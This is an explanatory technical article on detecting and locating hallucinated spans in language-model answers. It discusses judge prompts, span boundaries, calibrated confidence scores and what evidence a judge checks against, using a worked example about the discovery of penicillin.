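# Detecting incorrect spans in language-model answers, with calibrated confidence scores

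## What it means to check an answer span by span

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluent text whether or not it is true. A long answer often mixes correct and wrong statements, sometimes within a single sentence. Researchers call the wrong or unsupported parts hallucinations. Early detectors gave one verdict on the whole answer. In span-level checking, a checker marks the exact words that are wrong or unsupported. A span is a continuous stretch of characters, from a single word or number to a sentence. The checker can be a person, a small model trained for the job, or a general-purpose language model acting as a judge. Each span the judge marks is called a flag, and the judge can give each flag a probability that the marked words are an error.

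Checking span by span is useful mainly because errors tend to make up a small part of the text. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) pooled six datasets, containing 6,461 model-written texts, in which people had marked hallucinated words. The average text was 97 words long, and annotators had marked about 10 of them. In one set of news summaries, they had marked fewer than 4 words in 124. Marking the wrong words helps much more than labeling the whole text as containing errors, because an editor can fix those words and keep the rest, and a developer can use the marks to train a model to make fewer such errors.

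### A worked example

Suppose someone asks who discovered penicillin, when, and how it became a medicine, and a model answers:

> Penicillin was discovered by Alexander Fleming in 1929 at St Mary's Hospital in London. Fleming went on to turn it into a usable drug, and received the Nobel Prize for it in 1945.

The answer is invented for illustration, but the history is real and can be checked on the Nobel Prize website. According to the page *Sir Alexander Fleming*, in 1928 Fleming noticed a mould holding back the bacteria in a bowl. The year 1929 is an easy mistake to make because he published the finding then. The substance was unstable and hard to purify. *Sir Howard Florey* reports that Florey, who worked at Oxford, produced a pure form with Ernst Boris Chain and their colleagues at the start of the 1940s. *The Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine 1945* records that Fleming, Chain and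 Florey each received a third of the prize.

A judge with these pages to hand might return three flags:

| Quoted span | Position | Type of fault | Reason | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1929 | 50–54 | incorrect | Fleming made the discovery in 1928 | 0.95 |
| turn it into a usable drug | 107–133 | incorrect | Florey, Chain and colleagues at Oxford did that | 0.85 |
| received the Nobel Prize for it in 1945 | 139–178 | incomplete | True, but Fleming shared the prize with Florey and Chain | 0.40 |

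The scores are invented too, though their order makes sense. The date directly contradicts the evidence. The flag on the usable drug requires an inference, because the page on Florey credits the Oxford team with the purification but doesn't rule out that Fleming had a part in what followed. The Nobel clause contains nothing false, but it leaves out two names. Readers could reasonably disagree about whether that omission is an error, and the score of 0.40 is a guess that it probably isn't.

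### What goes in and what comes out

The judge works from a question, an answer and some evidence. The question determines what the answer has to cover. If the user had asked only for the year of Fleming's prize, few people would object to an answer that left out the other winners. The evidence is whatever the judge checks the answer against, which can be a supplied document, retrieved web pages, a reference answer or the judge's own knowledge.

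Huang and Lane converted all their datasets to this format, with one field each for the question, the context, the response and the list of hallucinated spans. Where the original task had no context, they added material that GPT-5 had retrieved. Commercial services use much the same inputs. A request to Microsoft's checking service for developers, documented in *Text Groundedness Detection Operations*, contains the text to check and up to 55,000 characters of sources. For question answering, it must also include the user's question.

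The output is a list of records like the rows of the table, each with a quoted span, its position, the type of fault, a reason and a confidence score. Most existing formats include only some of these five fields. Huang and Lane have their judge return only a list of quoted strings. In one worked example from their instructions, the answer names Berlin as the capital of France, and the correct output is a list containing only "Berlin". If an answer has no errors, the list is empty. Microsoft returns the flagged text with its position and length, plus a reason if the developer asks for one, but no probability for each flag.

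Human annotators have recorded more detail about each span, including the type of error and the reason for marking it. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is an annotated corpus of answers that models wrote from supplied documents. *LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) reprints one of the *RAGTruth* annotations, in which the span is "highest 75%", the type is "evident conflict", and the reason is that the source had "lowest 75% or highest 25%".

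In *SemEval-2025 Task 3*, Vázquez, Mickus and colleagues (2025) describe Mu-SHROOM, a competition they organised in 14 languages for systems that mark hallucinated spans. Vemula and Krishnamurthy (2025), who entered the competition, explain in *keepitsimple at SemEval-2025 Task 3* that the data format gives every span a start, an end and a probability. In the reference data, the probability is the share of human annotators who marked those characters, not a machine's confidence. A value of 0.67, for example, can mean that two out of three annotators marked them. The competing systems had to predict this share.

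In *HIVE*, Zhao, Yu and Zhao (2026) come closest to the full record, omitting only the span's position. To get labels for training a different kind of detector, they had a judge read each answer alongside the known correct ones. The judge returned a verdict, a confidence value, a fault type, the shortest suspect span copied word for word, and a brief rationale.

Positions are useful even when the judge has quoted the words, because a quotation can match more than one place in the answer. "Fleming" and "it" each occur twice in the penicillin answer. The positions in the table follow the Mu-SHROOM convention, in which counting starts at zero and the end is the first character after the span, so 50–54 covers the four digits of 1929. Microsoft reports every position in three counts, because the length of an accented letter or an emoji can depend on the text encoding.

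The type field varies most between projects. *RAGTruth* has four types: evident conflict with the source, subtle conflict with the source, evident baseless information and subtle baseless information. Other schemes sort errors by form, such as wrong entities and wrong relations between entities. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how tests of hallucination detectors differ, compared many of these lists and found that their categories match only loosely. One category in one list is often spread over several in another. The penicillin table uses a coarser scheme of incorrect, incomplete and misleading.

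### How large a piece to check

A checker also has to decide how large a unit of text to judge, and this choice changes how bad the same answer looks. The next table counts only the two spans flagged as incorrect and leaves out the Nobel clause.

| Unit | What the checker marks in the penicillin answer | Share of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Character | the characters of "1929" and "turn it into a usable drug" | 30 of 179 (17%) |
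| Word | the same two spans | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Entity (names and dates) | "1929" | 1 of 7 (14%) |
| Claim | the date of the discovery; who made the drug | 2 of 7 (29%) |
| Sentence | both sentences | 2 of 2 (100%) |
| Whole answer | the answer | 1 of 1 (100%) |

Marking individual characters gives the most precise boundaries. Vázquez and colleagues told their annotators to highlight the minimum number of characters that someone would have to edit or delete to make the answer correct. If only the last digit of 1929 were wrong, following that rule literally would mean highlighting just that digit. But they also told annotators to focus on content words, so most people would presumably mark the whole year.

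Detectors that label text usually work on tokens, the chunks of text a language model reads and writes, which are often words or pieces of words. (The table counts words because models divide text into tokens differently.) In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers that read a model's internal activations and score each token as the model produces it. They ran into the same boundary problem as the Mu-SHROOM annotators, and point out that in a span like "born in 2002", perhaps only the final "02" is wrong.

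Obeso and colleagues chose to label entities (people, organisations, places, dates and citations). An entity has a clear start and end, and a checker can look it up as soon as it appears. A claim, which is a single statement that can be checked by itself, lacks both advantages because the checker has to wait for the sentence to end and then restate its content, and the restated claim no longer lines up with the original words.

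Checking only entities can miss errors, though, as the penicillin answer shows. Every name and date in its second sentence is real, so an entity checker will find nothing wrong there unless it treats "Fleming" as a real name in the wrong place. Obeso and colleagues expect most wrong claims to contain a fabricated or misused entity of this sort. But their labels sometimes cover more than entities, such as the made-up phrase "at his residence in San Diego" in one legal text.

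Claims deal with the second sentence better, since "Fleming turned penicillin into a usable drug" is something a judge can look up and reject. The difficulty is in the counting. The table assumes seven claims:

- Fleming discovered penicillin.
- The discovery happened in 1929.
- It happened at St Mary's Hospital.
- St Mary's Hospital is in London.
- Fleming turned penicillin into a usable drug.
- Fleming received the Nobel Prize for penicillin.
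- The prize came in 1945.

Someone else could combine everything about the discovery into one claim. The answer would then have four claims, two of them false, and its error rate would rise from 29% to 50% even though its text is the same. Belikova and Rykov note more generally that the splitting rule is part of the measurement, so claim-level results from different rules are not interchangeable.

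Sentences are easy to separate, but checking whole sentences can flag correct details along with the error. Microsoft's sample response flags all 28 characters of "The sun rises from the west." although only one word is wrong. In the penicillin answer, a sentence-level checker would flag the correct references to Fleming, the hospital and London along with the wrong year.

A program can turn marked words into a verdict on the sentence or the answer. Obeso and colleagues, for example, score an entity by the highest score among its tokens. But recovering the faulty words from a verdict on the whole answer requires checking the answer again. Prompted judges generally return spans with no fixed unit. Huang and Lane ask theirs for the shortest spans that still capture the mistake. The penicillin flags are similarly short: one is a number and the other two are phrases. A separate problem is how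 much credit to give a judge for a span that overlaps a human's mark without matching it.

### Agreement with the world and agreement with a source

An answer is factual if it agrees with the world and faithful if it agrees with a given source, and it can fail on either count alone. If a student asks a model to summarize a school handout that dates the discovery to 1929 instead of 1928, a summary that repeats 1929 is faithful but false, while one that changes the date to 1928 without saying so is factual but unfaithful. Belikova and Rykov define factuality against world knowledge at a particular time, since a true statement about who holds an office can become false after an election.

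A body of evidence can support a statement, contradict it, or leave it undetermined. If the only evidence is the Nobel website's page on Fleming, it supports the claim that Fleming discovered penicillin and contradicts the date 1929. The page gives his affiliation as London University and doesn't mention a hospital, so St Mary's is undetermined, even though it is true. The claim that he developed the usable drug is also undetermined, because the page describes penicillin as the basis for later medication without crediting anyone with that work. Adding the page on Florey changes that verdict to contradicted, or very nearly so, even though the answer and the facts are the same.

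Many projects count undetermined statements as errors. Obeso and colleagues had a model with web search label each entity "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information", and treated the last two labels as hallucinations. Zhao and colleagues likewise counted an answer as wrong if their judge could not establish that it was right. Mu-SHROOM's definition of a hallucination has the same effect, because it covers facts that a provided reference does not support. *RAGTruth* labels contradicted statements as conflict and unsupported ones as baseless information.

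The merged rule would flag "St Mary's Hospital" if the judge had only the page on Fleming. That flag would be a false alarm if the user wants to know what happened in 1928, but correct if the user asked only for a summary of that page. A confidence score of 0.9 is therefore hard to interpret unless its definition states whether it is the probability that the words are false or the probability that the source doesn't support them.

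The Nobel clause doesn't fit neatly into any of this, because the evidence supports it but the judge still flagged it for what it leaves out. The record therefore has a separate field for the type of fault.

### What the confidence score is for

A score of 0.95 on "1929" is an estimated 95% probability that the flag marks a real error. The usefulness of such scores depends on their calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If the scores are well calibrated, about 80% of all flags scored 0.8 mark real errors. Discrimination is how well the scores rank real errors above false alarms, regardless of their absolute values.

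A judge can rank spans well without being well calibrated, or the reverse. Halving every score of a well-calibrated judge leaves the ranking unchanged but makes the probabilities far too low. A reader with time to check only one flag in the penicillin answer needs the ranking, which puts the date first. A program that deletes every span scored above 0.8 depends on the actual scores, and in this answer it would delete the date and the claim about the drug but keep the Nobel clause.

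## How a judge marks the faulty words

A judge can mark the faulty words in an answer in two main ways. In direct marking, it reads the whole answer beside the evidence and copies out the words that are wrong. In claim-based checking, it splits the answer into separate claims, checks each one, and then works out which words the false claims came from. Checking one claim at a time makes it harder to skip a statement, but splitting the answer loses track of the exact words behind each claim, and recovering them is difficult.

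### Direct marking

The judge learns what counts as a fault from its prompt, the written instructions that come with the answer. For the penicillin answer, a prompt could read:

> Compare the answer with the evidence. Find every part of the answer that is incorrect, incomplete or misleading. For each part, copy the faulty words exactly as they stand, and copy as few words as you can. Name the type of fault, explain it in one sentence, and estimate from 0 to 1 how likely it is to be a real error. If nothing is wrong, return an empty list.

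The question, the answer and the three Nobel pages would come next. A good judge would return the flags from the worked example without their positions. A program would then find each position by searching the answer for the quotation.

Most of these instructions have counterparts in published prompts. *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2025) prints a prompt that the team used in the Mu-SHROOM competition. It tells the model to read the context, analyze the answer, identify any spans that are incorrect, incomplete, misleading or irrelevant, and assign each a probability. The output has fields only for the text and the probability, so a reader can't tell which of the four faults led the judge to mark a span. Another entry, *CCNU at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), gives the model a role to play and a definition of hallucination, and has it explain why the marked words fit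 that definition.

The definition of a hallucination can be loose. *MSA at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Hikal, Nasreldin and Hamdi, 2025) defines one as any phrase, name, number or fact that the question doesn't support, and gives the judge only the question and the answer. Applied literally, this definition would mark nearly all of the penicillin answer as hallucinated, because the question doesn't mention Fleming or London. The system came first in Arabic and Basque, so the models must have relied on their own knowledge instead of applying the definition literally.

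Worked examples in the prompt can show what a good span looks like. In one that Huang and Lane use, a paragraph describes a woman boarding a train with a ticket that has no destination printed on it. The answer says that she got off the train with a ticket to Copenhagen. The correct output lists "got off" and "Copenhagen" separately and leaves out the accurate words between them. Another example contains an accurate news summary, for which the correct output is an empty list. Without an example like that, a judge might mark errors in every answer, even an accurate one.

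### Error categories from translation

Giving a judge a list of error types comes largely from machine translation, where researchers have long marked errors by category and severity. A common scheme, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), has broad categories such as accuracy, fluency, terminology and style, each with narrower subtypes. In 2023 Tom Kocmi and Christian Federmann built GEMBA-MQM, a GPT-4 prompt based on this scheme. *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (Semin, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) reports that the model returned a bulleted list with an error category and the faulty words on each line. A later system put tags around each error inside the translation and recorded the severity in the tag.

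Severity and confidence measure different things, and a program that decides which errors to fix first needs both numbers. In the penicillin answer, the judge marks the discovery date as wrong with near certainty, but being off by one year is a fairly small mistake. It marks the claim about the usable drug with slightly less confidence, but that error is more serious because it gives one man the credit for other people's work.

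Models seem to be poor judges of severity. *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (Štulc and Drchal, 2026) compared the errors that open-weight models and humans marked in translations from English into eight languages. The models labelled 71.8% of the minor errors as major. Štulc and Drchal scored the marks with F1, which combines the share of marked text that is faulty with the share of faulty text that the model marked. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 34 out of 100 when only the location counted, and 14 when the severity had to match too.

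In *Rubric-as-Experts*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that showing a model more MQM error subtypes made it catch more errors but also raise more false alarms. They therefore trained small classifiers to choose which categories each translation needs and how many subtypes to show. With these classifiers, an 8-billion-parameter model found close to 70% of the faulty words in Chinese–English translations, but its F1 score of only about 34 implies that humans had marked fewer than a quarter of the words it flagged. Long lists of factual error types may also lead to more false alarms, though Xu and colleagues tested only translations.

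### From quotations to positions

A judge can point to the wrong date in three ways.

| Method | What the judge writes | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Quoting | `1929` | The quotation matches nothing in the answer, or matches several places |
| Giving positions | `50–54` | The judge miscounts |
| Tagging | The whole answer, with `<<1929>>` in place of `1929` | The judge changes the text while copying it |

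Language models are bad at giving positions, even though this method looks the simplest. They process tokens, not characters, and have no direct way to look up a character's number. Semin and colleagues compared the methods on four open-weight models. In one Czech translation, a model returned the positions 247–261, which started in the middle of one word and ended one letter into another. On the task of finding names in text, Llama 3.3 70B had an F1 score of 28 with positions and 82 with quotations. Printing a position before every word of the input raised the position score to 70.

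Quoting replaces counting with copying, which models do better but not perfectly. They tend to tidy up text as they copy it, for example by removing the spaces around a hyphen or correcting a typo, and sometimes they correct a false statement. This is a particular problem for an error detector, because a judge that returns "1928" as the faulty text in the penicillin answer has detected the mistake, but a search of the answer for "1928" finds nothing.

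Štulc and Drchal measured how often copying fails. When they asked models to return each span with a few surrounding words, 8.5% of the spans came with surrounding words that weren't in the input. On long legal passages, the figure was 22.4%. Tagging requires copying the entire text, and 34.6% of the tagged copies differed from the original. Štulc and Drchal threw out all the marks in those copies. Semin and colleagues scored altered copies less strictly and found tagging the most consistent method across their tasks.

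#### Paraphrased quotations

The cheapest protection is to ask for exact copies. Hikal and colleagues tell the judge to match the answer character for character, including punctuation, capitals and spaces, and to keep Persian and Arabic numerals in their own script. They also use fuzzy matching, which accepts a quotation that is nearly right. It relies on the edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other:

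similarity = 1 − edit distance ÷ length of the longer text

The paper accepts a match at 0.9 or above. Its formula compares the judge's quotation with a span marked by a person, which exists only in test data. For a new answer, a program would have to compare the quotation with stretches of the answer.

If the judge misquotes the penicillin answer as "turn it into a useable drug", the edit distance is 1 and the longer text has 27 characters, so the similarity is 0.96 and the program accepts the match. If the judge paraphrases the words as "made it a usable drug", the similarity falls to 0.65 and the program rejects it. If the judge returns "1928" for "1929", the similarity is only 0.75, because one wrong digit is a quarter of the text. Long quotations can match too easily. If an answer contains two long sentences that differ only in a year, a quotation of either will match both.

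When the program rejects a quotation, it can return it to the judge and ask for the exact words instead of dropping the flag. This requires another call to the model.

#### Forcing an exact copy

Another solution is to prevent inexact copying. A language model writes by choosing one token at a time, and a program that controls this process can block some of the choices. Štulc and Drchal allow only tokens that continue the original text or belong to a tag. The program tracks how far the copy has got, so it can record the position of every tag. Of 255,312 texts produced this way, all but 0.022% reproduced the input exactly. The failures occurred when models reached their token limit or never finished reasoning.

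This method makes the position of each mark exact, but the model still has to choose the right words. Having to go through every word in turn seems to make it mark too much. On the legal passages, its spans averaged 138 characters, compared with 63 for the human ones. Quoting with context was more accurate than this method on four of the six datasets. This method also requires access to the model's token choices, so it doesn't work with a chat service that returns only text. For a judge behind such a service, the best choice is probably to quote the faulty words with a few extra words of context and search the answer for that quote.

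#### Repeated words and overlapping flags

Even an exact quotation is ambiguous when the word is repeated, as "Fleming" is, because a simple search stops at the first match. Searching for "it" is worse, because the first match is inside the word "Hospital". Quoting "Fleming went on" identifies the right "Fleming", but the record must also mark which of those words are faulty.

Alternatively, the judge can give the number of the occurrence, such as the second "Fleming". When Semin and colleagues tested this on random word sequences designed to contain repeated phrases, Llama's F1 score rose from 49 to 87. They saw no clear benefit for names and translation errors, where repeats are rare. The judge also has to do some of the counting that quotations avoid, though counting to two is much easier than counting to 107.

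Flags can also overlap. A judge might flag "turn it into a usable drug" and then the whole clause starting with "Fleming". Xu and colleagues merge overlapping spans and discard invalid ones. Merging is harmless when two flags mark the same words for the same reason, but here it would keep the longer span and lose the more precise one. If the flags have different types or confidence scores, the program also needs a rule for choosing which type or score to keep.

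#### One fault in two places

Some faults don't fit into a single stretch of text. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting*, give the example of an answer about David Sandberg's debut as a director. The answer names the 1993 film *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* and adds that it won the top prize at Cannes. A person correcting it changed the year to 2016 and the title to *Lights Out*, kept the word "film" between them, and deleted the sentence about the prize.

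One mistake in the answer, confusing one director's film with another's, led to three separate deletions. A single flag from the year to the end of the title would include the correct word "film". Three flags would count the same mistake three times, possibly with three different confidence scores. Most formats force this choice because they allow only one start and one end per flag. Giving related flags a shared number would solve the problem.

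### Splitting the answer into claims

Claim-based checking is older than most of the span-marking systems described here. In 2023 Sewon Min and colleagues published FActScore, which measures how accurate a long text is. It breaks a model-written biography into atomic facts, which are short statements with one piece of information each, and checks each one against Wikipedia. The score is the percentage of facts that Wikipedia supports, so FActScore doesn't have to identify which words produced a false fact.

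Later projects added that step. According to Huang and Lane, HalluEntity, one of the datasets in their collection, applies the FActScore procedure to biographies written by GPT-3.5, then maps the facts back to the names and other entities in the text. People verified the 157 resulting examples.

Three of the claims in the penicillin answer show how the route works:

| Words in the answer | Claim rewritten to stand alone | Verdict | Words to flag |
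|---|---|---|---|
| in 1929 | The discovery of penicillin happened in 1929. | Contradicted | "1929" |
| Fleming went on to turn it into a usable drug | Alexander Fleming turned penicillin into a usable drug. | Contradicted, or very nearly | "Fleming" or "turn it into a usable drug" |
| received the Nobel Prize for it | Alexander Fleming received the Nobel Prize for penicillin. | Supported | None |

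The claim has to be rewritten because nobody can check "turn it into a usable drug" without knowing who did this and what "it" refers to. But the rewritten claim takes "Alexander" and "penicillin" from the first sentence and changes the verb, so a plain text search can't find it in the answer. Another model call is needed to match the claim to the words it came from. This is easy for the date, but for the drug, "Fleming" and "turn it into a usable drug" are both reasonable choices.

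The routes also give different results for the Nobel clause. The claim is true, so claim-based checking does not flag it. A judge that reads the whole answer can detect that two winners are missing, although omissions are hard to mark for other reasons.

#### How the split changes the result

Belikova and Rykov warn that different splitting rules give different error rates, a problem mainly for scores that count claims. If a splitter produces both "Fleming discovered penicillin in 1929" and "The discovery at St Mary's happened in 1929", one wrong year makes two claims false. After a program traces both back to the answer and merges the duplicates, only one flag on "1929" remains. Splitting too finely therefore harms span marking less than it harms claim counts, though each extra claim requires another check.

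Splitting too coarsely is worse for span marking. If the whole first sentence is one claim, the judge can correctly reject it without identifying whether the person, the year or the hospital is wrong. The final step then still has to find the error. Splitting too finely can also cause problems, because a fragment can lose the context that made it false. For example, "Penicillin became a usable drug" is true, but it leaves out Fleming's name and so loses the error.

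One way to keep the link to the original words is to leave them unchanged. Elchafei and Abu-Elkheir (2025), in *Hallucination Detectives at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, divide an answer by semantic role, labeling who did what, when and where. In the penicillin answer, "in 1929" would be the time of the discovery and "at St Mary's Hospital in London" the place. A smaller model, trained to judge whether one text follows from another, compares each part with retrieved text. Because the parts are still words from the answer, the location of a failed part is already known. However, a date alone is harder to check than a full claim. If the retrieved page mentions 1929 as the year when Fleming published the finding, the date might seem supported.

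### The UCSC system

The Santa Cruz team tried both routes on the same questions, along with a method based on rewriting the answer. Their system has three stages:

1. **Context retrieval.** The system searches the web for evidence, using either the question or queries built from the claims in the answer. For the penicillin answer, the question would mostly bring up pages about the discovery and the drug, while the claims would also prompt a search about St Mary's Hospital.
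2. **Detection.** A model compares the answer with the retrieved text and finds content that is false or that the text doesn't support.
3. **Mapping.** The system turns that content into character positions in the answer.

Huang and colleagues tested three pairs of detection and mapping methods on English answers. They scored each pair by its overlap with the human marks, which is the number of characters that both marked divided by the number that either marked.

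| Detection | Mapping | Model | Overlap, searching with the question | Overlap, searching with the claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy out unsupported text | Search for the exact words | GPT-4o mini | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Split the answer into facts and check each | Ask a model which words each false fact came from | GPT-4o mini | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Correct the answer with as few changes as possible | Compare the two versions | o1 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

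Direct marking scored more than twice as high as claim-based checking with the same model. The team read through the results and found that the claim checker was reasonably good at spotting false facts. The failures came from the mapping, which they call "extremely unreliable".

This is strong evidence that mapping claims back to the answer's words can ruin an otherwise sound check, but weaker evidence against claim splitting in general. The team checked the facts against a knowledge graph (a network of entities and the relations between them) built from the retrieved text, rather than against the text itself, which may also have reduced accuracy. GPT-4o mini is also a small model from 2024, and current models may be better at the mapping.

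In the correction method, a model corrects the answer and a program flags the words that the model deleted or replaced, so no quotations are needed. If the model changed the penicillin answer to give 1928 as the date and Florey and Chain as the people who developed the drug, the program would flag "1929" and the second "Fleming". The program can't flag an error that the model corrects only by adding words, such as "with Florey and Chain" in the Nobel clause. The method did nearly as well as direct marking, but it used o1, a reasoning model that needs much more computation.

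The team also improved its results with automatic prompt optimization, in which a program proposed new instructions and examples, tested them on labeled answers, and used the results to propose better ones. With GPT-4o and direct marking, this raised the overlap on the English test from 0.55 to as much as 0.61. Ranked by overlap against 42 other teams, the team's submissions placed in the top two in 11 of the 14 languages. For GPT-4o mini, at least, better evidence helped more than better prompts. Its overlap was only 0.44 without retrieved text.

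### Where a flag should end

The mapping problem would be easier if everyone agreed on which words are faulty. Different rules give different spans, even when the judge and the human annotator agree about the facts:

| Rule | Wrong date | Wrong credit for the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest stretch whose replacement makes the sentence true | the final "9" | "Fleming" |
| Smallest stretch whose removal gets rid of the error | "1929" | "turn it into a usable drug" |
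| Words an editor would delete to leave a clean sentence | "in 1929" | "went on to turn it into a usable drug, and" |
| The whole false statement | the discovery clause up to "1929" | "Fleming went on to turn it into a usable drug" |

The replacement rule, which is close to the one in the Mu-SHROOM guidelines, produces short flags and shows what a correction would have to change. Replacing the second "Fleming" with "Florey and Chain" makes the rest of the sentence true, including the part about the prize. But the flagged span in the worked example is "turn it into a usable drug", which is almost four times as long as "Fleming". The longer flag makes sense if the sentence is about what Fleming did next, and the shorter one if it is about who made the drug.

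The rule also has a loophole, because the smallest change that makes a false sentence true is often to insert "not" or "never", which replaces no words. A workable version must require that the corrected sentence still answers the question, and should treat a number or name as a single unit.

Hikal and colleagues use the removal rule: they ask for the smallest spans whose removal eliminates the hallucination. This suits a program that deletes errors without correcting them. Removing the second "Fleming" wouldn't be enough, because readers would assume the sentence was still about him. But removing "turn it into a usable drug" leaves "Fleming went on to, and received the Nobel Prize", so the program would then have to repair the grammar.

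Whole words are not always the right unit either. In the translation data that Štulc and Drchal used, 22% of the human error marks began or ended inside a word, usually at a wrong grammatical ending. In Chinese, which has no spaces between words, the Mu-SHROOM marks sometimes split a word in ways that are hard to explain. In one answer that Liu and colleagues cite, the marks cover only the first two of the three characters in the word for "producer". They also note that for the same mistake, some annotators mark the main noun, others the full noun phrase, and others the entire sentence.

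To avoid asking people to mark where each error starts and ends, Liu and colleagues had them correct the answers instead. Forty participants rewrote 150 Chinese answers from Mu-SHROOM, four to each answer, while software recorded what they deleted. The participants found more errors than the original annotators and agreed with one another more often. Rewriting may not fully explain the difference, because the participants could use Google or GPT-4o, while the original annotators had Wikipedia.

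People and models both have trouble judging where a faulty span should start and end. When members of the Santa Cruz team marked the English practice answers themselves, their average overlap with the official marks was only 0.43. They suspected that they had used different evidence and followed different guidelines from the official annotators. Some datasets in *SHAM-Bench* tend to have minimal spans, while others have broader ones. Huang and Lane asked GPT-5 mini for spans as short as possible, but when its marks ran past the human ones, they were on average 23 words longer. A prompt for a particular dataset or product therefore needs its own examples of where a span should start and end, because "as short as possible" is too vague.

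## What the judge checks the answer against

A judge can reach opposite verdicts on the same words if its evidence changes. Each kind of evidence exposes some faults and hides others.

| Evidence | What the judge receives besides the question and answer | Faults it can find | Faults that stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own knowledge | Nothing | Mistakes about well-known facts, and contradictions within the answer | Mistakes about obscure or recent facts, and false beliefs that the judge shares with the writer |
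| Supplied document | The source that the answer should follow | Conflicts with the source, including details that the judge couldn't otherwise know | Mistakes that the source also contains |
| Reference answer | One or more answers known to be correct | A wrong answer to a question with one right answer | Mistakes in details that the reference doesn't cover |
| Search results | Passages from Wikipedia or the web | Mistakes about obscure or recent facts, if the search finds the right page | Mistakes that the pages repeat |

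### The judge's own knowledge

The discovery of penicillin is so famous that a good judge can recognize 1929 as the wrong year without documents. Long answers about less familiar subjects are harder to check this way. Obeso and colleagues asked two Llama models whether sentences in their own answers contained a hallucination. They measured the results with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen faulty sentence gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing would give 0.5. The models scored 0.81–0.89 on short trivia answers but only 0.58–0.68 on long answers. Newer models know more, but they also write about more obscure subjects.

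A judge can also make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the answer, because language models learn from much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Some of this agreement may only mean that certain wrong options are more plausible, but a judge that makes the same mistake will still pass the error. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Choosing a judge from another company therefore helps only partly.

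Adding more judges also helps less than it seems to, because their errors are correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. They estimate that the ten provide about as much information as 3.5 independent judges, which matches the usual formula for correlated measurements: 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5.

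### A supplied document

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tests how much a judge gains from seeing the source by giving the same judges the same instructions with and without it. In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and answered that they didn't contain enough information to tell, but one of them gave a range of $100–$300 per square foot. A judge that saw only the answer found nothing wrong in three attempts, but flagged the answer after seeing the passages. The mistake was about what the passages contained, so knowing more about building costs wouldn't have helped the judge.

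The main comparison used 300 answers from *RAGTruth*, 250 of them with errors that people had marked. A second test used 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims that the judge flags and the share of supported claims that it does not flag, so guessing gives 0.5. The ranges cover three judges: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

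| Measure | Without the source | With the source |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on the marked errors | 0.19–0.22 | 0.34–0.48 |
| Share of text flagged in error-free answers | 73–80% | 25–57% |
| Balanced accuracy on the claims | 0.57–0.59 | 0.78–0.80 |

The worst judge with the source beat the best judge without it on all three measures. Opus cost 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini, but Opus without the source still did worse than Gemini with it.

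Giving the judge the source seems to help mostly by reducing false alarms. In a larger *RAGTruth* sample, the judge found 65% of errors without the source and 91% with it when a small model decided whether each complaint described a marked error. When any overlap between the quoted text and a marked error counted, the share fell from 95% to 92%. Counting any overlap gives the judge without the source too much credit, because a judge that quotes most of an answer will hit nearly every error by accident.

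False alarms can make answers worse if a program acts on them. In a separate test on following instructions, a model revised its answers using criticism from a judge that wasn't given the instructions. The share of requirements that the answers met fell from 84% to 70%. Telling the model to revise its answers without the judge's criticism raised the share to 87%.

Giving the judge the wrong source can be worse than giving it none. The judge raised 12.4 false alarms per error-free answer with no passages, 20.9 with the passages for a different question, and 7.5 with the correct passages. These counts are high partly because Kumar and colleagues pooled the judge's flags from three runs.

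The judge can work nearly as well from a small part of the source, however. With only the three sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, it found 91% of the marked errors, compared with 93% for the full source. False alarms rose slightly, from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. With the full source, numbering the sentences and requiring the judge to cite one for each flag reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88.

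These results don't hold for every task. On summaries of long documents, giving the judge the source raised its balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700, and on translations out of English it made the judge worse. The researchers also recorded numerical predictions in advance, and only 32 of the 81 they tested met their targets. The gap between judges with and without the source is much better supported than the theory behind those predictions.

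### A reference answer

Many tests of language models already have a correct answer for each question, so giving it to the judge costs almost nothing. Whether it helps depends on how many correct answers are possible. Kumar and colleagues tested this on 632 sentences from news summaries, using a summary written by a person as the reference:

| Evidence | Balanced accuracy | Correct sentences flagged |
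|---|---|---|
| None | 0.565 | 80% |
| Reference summary | 0.552 | 85% |
| Article | 0.769 | 31% |
| Article and reference summary | 0.618 | 70% |

The judge did much worse when it was given a correct reference summary along with the article. Two good summaries can mention different facts, and the judge seems to have flagged true sentences because they weren't in the reference. On short questions with one right answer, a reference answer raised balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.919, while supporting passages raised it to 0.852.

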